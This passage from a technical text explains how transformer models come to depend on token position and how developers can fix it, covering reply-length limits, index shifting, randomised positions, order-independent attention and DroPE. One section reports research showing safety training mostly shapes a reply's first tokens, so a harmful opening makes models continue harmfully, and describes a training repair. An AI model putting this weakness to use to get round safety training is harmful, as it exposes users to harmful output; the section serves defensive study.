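A developer can change how a model depends on position through the training data, the position indices or the attention calculation. Changing the data doesn't require changing the model's architecture. Balanced training examples removed most of the bias in the search models described in the previous section. Moving sensitive text deeper into the window works less well, because models that could not reproduce such passages verbatim had still learned much of their content.

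The right remedy depends on what the model responds to. A code model that begins files with a licence notice might rely on index 0, on the start token or on the absence of earlier text. Shifting the indices would not help if the model relied on the start token.

### Reply length and the fine-tuning data

In 2024 many chat models could read 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when users asked for far more. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced this limit to fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on example conversations. They made three versions of a fine-tuning set, with replies capped at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and trained a copy of GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on each. The longest replies from the three copies were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

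A reply ends when the model produces a special end token, which it learns to predict like any other token. Suppose that 1,000 example replies reach 1,500 words and none reaches 2,000. All 1,000 then end between those lengths, so training raises the probability of the end token in that range, and the data contains no replies beyond 2,000 words that would lower it.

The window index cannot explain the limit, because the models still answered prompts of 50,000 tokens, after which even the first word of a reply has a far higher index than any word in a 2,000-word reply to a short question. A model might count from the start of its reply, or it might plan a text of familiar length and stop after the concluding paragraph. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. One test would be to request a very long text and measure where the end token becomes likely. If that happens only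 after a conclusion, the cue is probably in the text, but if it happens in the middle of an argument, a count is more plausible.

Bai and colleagues then made the missing examples. They had an existing model write an outline with a word target for each part, and then write the parts in order. This produced 6,000 replies of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models fine-tuned on these replies together with ordinary conversations could write more than 10,000 words. The main difficulty is producing good long examples, because the new model may also learn their faults, such as repetition across parts.

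### Safety training and the first tokens of a reply

Safety training can also concentrate its effect at one place in the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. They gave both models the same harmful request $x$ and the same first tokens of a harmful answer $y$, then compared their predictions for the next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

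$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \ln \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, for example, it is 1.76 if the chat model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.10, it is only 0.002.

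The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin. This is probably because refusals in the training data usually start with the first word, and base models also tended to continue refusing when given the opening words of a refusal. Raising the probability of those opening words therefore produces most of the desired reply with little change to later predictions.

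This behaviour probably depends on the text so far, including the marker that opens the model's turn. The reply index alone does not explain it, because at the same index a model may continue either a refusal or a harmful answer, depending on the words already in the reply.

Qi and colleagues repaired the pattern by training the model on examples in which a reply begins to comply with a harmful request and then changes to a refusal. The change came after a varying number of tokens, up to 100, while other examples refused from the start. They also included ordinary requests with the original model's answers, to preserve its usefulness. After this training, the model's divergence from the base model extended further into the reply. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A developer who uses this repair should also check whether the model refuses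 harmless requests or breaks off good answers.

### Shifting every index by the same amount

Sometimes a developer cannot rearrange the data, for example because real documents have regular openings. Randomly shifting the position indices weakens the link between content and index without changing the text. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) applied such shifts to sinusoidal position vectors in a translation model. For each training sequence, they drew an offset $k$ between 0 and 500 and replaced the vector for position $t$ with the one for $t + k$, which kept the distances between tokens the same. At test time they set $k$ to 0.

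To test the effect, they trained models on inputs of ten joined sentences, then moved the first sentence to the end and scored its translation again:

| Training | BLEU, original order | BLEU, first sentence moved to end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sinusoids | 28.81 | 20.74 |
| Random shifts | 28.51 | 27.06 |

The sentences came from the training data, so new vocabulary cannot explain the drop. Shifts reduced the drop from 8.07 points to 1.45. Moving the sentence also changed its neighbours, which may explain part of the remaining 1.45 points. When only the offset changed, the encoder's internal vectors stayed almost identical.

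The shifts had almost no effect on training speed. With shifts, the test score went from 30.46 to 30.49 on ordinary translation and from 38.23 to 39.09 on new ten-sentence inputs. Predictions improved most for rare words. Kiyono and colleagues suggest this is because a rare word occurs at few positions in the training data, and shifting places it at more positions.

A shift does not completely hide the start of a text. Index 0 still occurs only at the first token, although only one training sequence in 501 has offset 0. Testing always uses offset 0, so repeating the tests at other offsets would be worthwhile. In a decoder, the causal mask also reveals the start, whatever the indices are.

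Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *CAPE*, vary the positions in more ways, with the stated aim of preventing false associations between content and position. If $\bar t$ is the average position in the sequence, the training position becomes

$$t' = \lambda\,(t - \bar t + \Delta + \varepsilon_t).$$

The shift $\Delta$ is the same for every token, $\varepsilon_t$ moves each token slightly, and $\lambda$ stretches or compresses all the distances. On English-to-French translation, CAPE scored 41.59 BLEU with shifts of up to 5 positions and 41.48 with shifts of up to 50, compared with 41.13 for ordinary sinusoids. With shifts of up to 5, the model can still infer much of a token's position in a 30-token sentence. Since the larger shifts did no better, hiding absolute position probably does not explain the gain.

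Likhomanenko and colleagues also had to add a token to mark the beginning of each source sentence, because the positions no longer marked it. The model can then use that token to learn patterns tied to the start of the sentence. Their method helped more in speech recognition, where recordings vary greatly in length.

As *SeqPE* (2025) notes, whole-input shifts have no effect with rotary encoding or ALiBi. Changing those models requires different gaps between tokens.

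### Spreading the indices over a larger range

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, change the gaps between position indices. For a text of $n$ tokens, they draw $n$ different indices from 1 to a large number $L$, sort them and assign them in order. A four-token text might receive the indices 12, 300, 301 and 1,740. With a learned table, this also trains rows that ordinary short texts never reach. Singh and colleagues note that this removes the failure caused by untrained rows.

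The average gap between the position indices of neighbouring tokens in an $n$-token text is $(L+1)/(n+1)$. With $L = 2{,}048$, it is about 50 for a 40-token text and 4 for a 500-token text. Only 2% of neighbours in the shorter text have consecutive indices, so the model has to rely more on order than on exact distance.

Ruoss and colleagues trained encoders on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. Over 15 artificial tasks, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points on average. The table gives accuracy for four tasks on which guessing scores 50%:

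| Task | Sinusoidal | Sinusoidal, randomised | Rotary | Rotary, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 50.6 | 75.6 | 51.9 | 69.9 |
| Restore a missing symbol in a repeated string | 51.3 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 88.7 |
| Add binary numbers | 49.8 | 64.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 |
| Check whether a count is even | 50.5 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 52.3 |

These are the best results from 30 runs of each model, so a typical run would do worse. A model can also still infer much about a token's place in the text from randomised indices, because the first token usually gets a low index and the last a high one. Randomised indices therefore help with unfamiliar lengths but are a poor choice for removing a learned pattern tied to the start or end of the text.

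In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace the whole-number indices with random decimal numbers from a fixed range during training. During testing, they space the tokens evenly over the same range, however many there are. With this method, a model with sinusoidal encodings was roughly 80% accurate at copying inputs twice as long as those in training.

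The spacing of test positions has to match the distribution of training positions. On a copying task with rotary encoding, accuracy on longer inputs was 83.7% when the training positions came from a uniform distribution. When they came from a bell-shaped distribution, accuracy was zero with evenly spaced test positions and 81.9% with test positions spaced to match. In language models of about 100 million parameters, average accuracy on longer questions rose from 34.47% to 35.78%. Most of that gain came from two of the seven tests, and scores on three others fell slightly.

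Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, applied the idea to larger pretrained models. YaRN extends rotary encoding by slowing its low-frequency rotations. During fine-tuning, they sampled indices from a range that grew over time, so the model met distant rotations while reading short texts. Qwen2.5-7B trained on examples of up to 8,000 tokens, in which it had to combine three facts scattered through a text. Its accuracy was:

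| Fine-tuning | Up to 8,000 tokens | 16,000–128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indices | 95.1% | 83.6% | 63.0% |
| YaRN | 90.5% | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| YaRN with random indices | 91.4% | 90.3% | 83.9% |

The method helped most at the longest length but lowered scores by 3.7 points at the lengths used in training. On questions about natural documents, it scored higher than YaRN alone by 1.5 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Olmo3-7B. It therefore makes sense mainly when real inputs will be much longer than the training examples.

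### Training a rotary model to ignore an index gap

A developer may instead want a rotary model to give the same answer wherever the evidence appears in the text. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, train for this by running each text through the model twice. In the second run, they add a random number to every position index after a randomly chosen point. The words and the causal mask stay the same, but the later tokens are now encoded as farther from the earlier ones.

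The loss is the ordinary next-token loss from the first run plus a penalty for any difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{shifted}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

The gradient of the penalty passes only through the shifted run, so training moves the shifted predictions towards the ordinary ones. The runs differ only in their indices, so the penalty directly targets dependence on the index.

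When Llama-3-8B was trained on books in windows of 64,000 tokens, shifting the position indices raised its score at that length on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tests, from 57.25 with ordinary training to 69.29. In one test that requires finding an item among many similar ones, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 82.6% and varied much less with the item's position. In a shorter experiment, adding random noise to the attention scores instead of shifting the indices gave almost no benefit, so the gain does not come only from running the model a second time.

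A simpler method that trains only on shifted indices reached 67.47, so the second prediction added less than two points to the average. Although the average rose, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 43.9% on a test that requires following a chain of variable assignments. For Qwen-3-4B at 256,000 tokens, the overall gain was only about one point. Each training step takes about 1.6 times as long as in ordinary training, but ordinary training still scored lower when given the same total time.

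### Making the answer independent of document order

When the order of several documents or answer options has no meaning, a developer can remove its influence at inference time. The simplest way is to run the model with the items in different orders and average its predictions. *Hearing the Order* (2025) reports that such methods consistently reduce position bias but need more computation. With four options, it takes four runs to put each option in every position once. Covering every order takes 24 runs for four options and is infeasible for 20 documents.

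*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that changes the attention calculation and needs no training. PINE lets tokens in each document attend to all the other documents, while the causal mask still applies within a document. For each document, it measures how much attention the document would give the others without rotary encoding, then assigns position indices that place the most relevant ones nearest to it. If document 1 would attend more to document 2 than to document 3, PINE treats the order as 3, 2, 1.

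No step in this calculation uses the order of the documents in the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that if every layer and head uses the method, the output is the same for every order. This removes the influence of both the position indices and the mask between documents. But a preference for the letter A would remain, because the letter is part of the text.

Their main test asked models to choose the better of two answers to reasoning problems. A model without bias would score the same whether the better answer came first or second. The average column in this table follows from those two scores:

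| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

PINE certainly removes order effects, but it is much less certain that it improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases. But a random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for all five models in the table it scored at least 3.5 points below that average. Compared with the average, PINE scored 3.5 points higher for Llama-3-70B, barely higher for Llama-3-8B, and 6.9 points lower for Qwen-1.5-72B.

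On questions about retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. It took about twice as long as ordinary processing to compare two answers and eight times as long to process 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimised the code. PINE also requires access to the network's internals, which users of a closed model don't have. They can still average results over different input orders, or turn on extended reasoning, which nearly removed the position gaps in DeepSeek-V3.2 when Li and colleagues tested it.

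### Removing the encoding after pretraining

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) propose DroPE in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. The method removes rotary encoding from a trained model, then trains the model briefly at its original context length so that it can adjust to the change.

One paper argues that rotary encoding is useful mainly early in training. If every token in a text is identical, a decoder without positional encoding gives all visible tokens equal attention, and the gradients for its query and key matrices are zero. Token embeddings are nearly alike when training starts, so a decoder without positional encoding begins close to this state and is slow to develop heads that attend to particular positions. Rotary encoding distinguishes tokens by their positions from the first training step.

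Rotary encodings cause problems when a trained model is extended to longer inputs, because slowing the rotations, as YaRN does, changes the attention between distant tokens. In one test, a model extended with YaRN kept a steady perplexity but retrieved information about as poorly as a model that was given only enough of the text to fill one training window.

Gelberg and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model used rotary encoding for the first 14 billion and no encoding for the rest, and it matched the final perplexity of the model that kept rotary encoding throughout. The table gives success rates in percent for three retrieval tasks at twice the training length:

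| Model | Several keys | One key among many | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| Rotary with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on each task but still failed more often than it succeeded. When it was applied to an existing model with 360 million parameters, the model recovered more than 95% of its original performance after less than 5 billion tokens of further training, or 0.8% of its pretraining. Llama2-7B, after 20 billion tokens of further training with DroPE, averaged 26.08 on three sets of long-document tasks, compared with 21.88 for the best scaling method.

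Developers have since tried DroPE at larger scale. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes applying it to a 120-billion-parameter model before the final stage of training, when the learning rate is low and the weights change less easily. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a RULER score of 85.0 at 64,000 tokens with DroPE and 76.9 with YaRN, and the released model uses DroPE. The paper attributes the result partly to the model's recurrent layers, which carry order information without rotary encoding. An ordinary transformer may therefore gain less.

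In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start without a positional encoding had a perplexity of 21.0 late in its training window, compared with 17.2 to 17.5 for models with one, and it failed beyond the window. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) compared different ratios of rotary to NoPE heads. Three rotary heads for each NoPE head worked best in most cases, and a larger share of NoPE heads weakened performance on longer texts.

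DroPE's published tests concern length and do not establish that it reduces position bias. DroPE leaves the causal mask in place, and in the small networks of the previous section, a causal mask without a positional encoding favoured early tokens. A developer who wants a model to treat evidence equally throughout a document still has to test whether it does.

### When position should matter

In a fixed-format record, what a digit means depends on its position. For example, tokens 0 to 7 might always hold a date and tokens 8 to 17 an account number. Random gaps between indices would make the boundary between fields less clear, while shifting every index in the record by the same amount would preserve it. If several records share a window, restarting the index at each record gives each field the same indices in every record. A tester can check whether the model uses position by removing the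 field labels and separators, or by putting the same digits in different fields.

Arithmetic depends on each digit's position within its number. To add 345 and 67, a model has to match the 5 with the 7, but the distance between matching digits in the text changes with the lengths of the numbers. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write each number with its last digit first and give every digit a learned vector for its position within the number. The 5 and the 7 then have the same position vector, as do the 4 and the 6.

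During training, this count starts at a random value, so that short numbers also train the vectors needed for long ones. This is a random shift like the one in SHAPE, but it preserves the alignment between digits. That alignment matters because the answer to a sum should depend on where each digit sits within its number, but not on where the whole sum sits in the window. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

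### Choosing a change and testing it again

1. Decide which movements should leave the answer unchanged. A search result should usually count the same in any place, but a field in a record should not.
2. Find the cue. Change the indices while keeping the words, then change the start token, labels or preceding text while keeping the indices. For a rotary model, the first test needs a gap within the text.
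3. If the training data has the same skew as the model, vary the position of the relevant material and retrain. Keep the skew if real inputs share it and errors elsewhere are acceptable.
4. If the data cannot change, use whole-text shifts for absolute position vectors and index gaps for rotary encoding. Use randomised indices or DroPE when the problem is length.
5. If retraining is impossible and the order of items has no meaning, average over orders or use order-independent attention.

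Each retest should repeat the original measurement on new examples and include a task that the change could harm:

| Change | Check that it worked | Check for damage |
|---|---|---|
| More varied evidence positions | Score at each position in real documents | Average score on the intended task |
| Longer example replies | Length and quality when users request long texts | Answers to short questions |
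| Refusals at varied depths | Divergence from the base model at each reply token | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Whole-text shifts | Same text at several offsets | Tasks that need the start of the text |
| Random indices or index gaps | Score by evidence position and input length | Training-length inputs and tasks that track order |
| Averaging or order-independent attention | Same answer in every order, with labels also shuffled | Accuracy against the average over orders, and running time |
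| DroPE | Retrieval from every part of short and long inputs | Original benchmarks and tasks that need exact distances |
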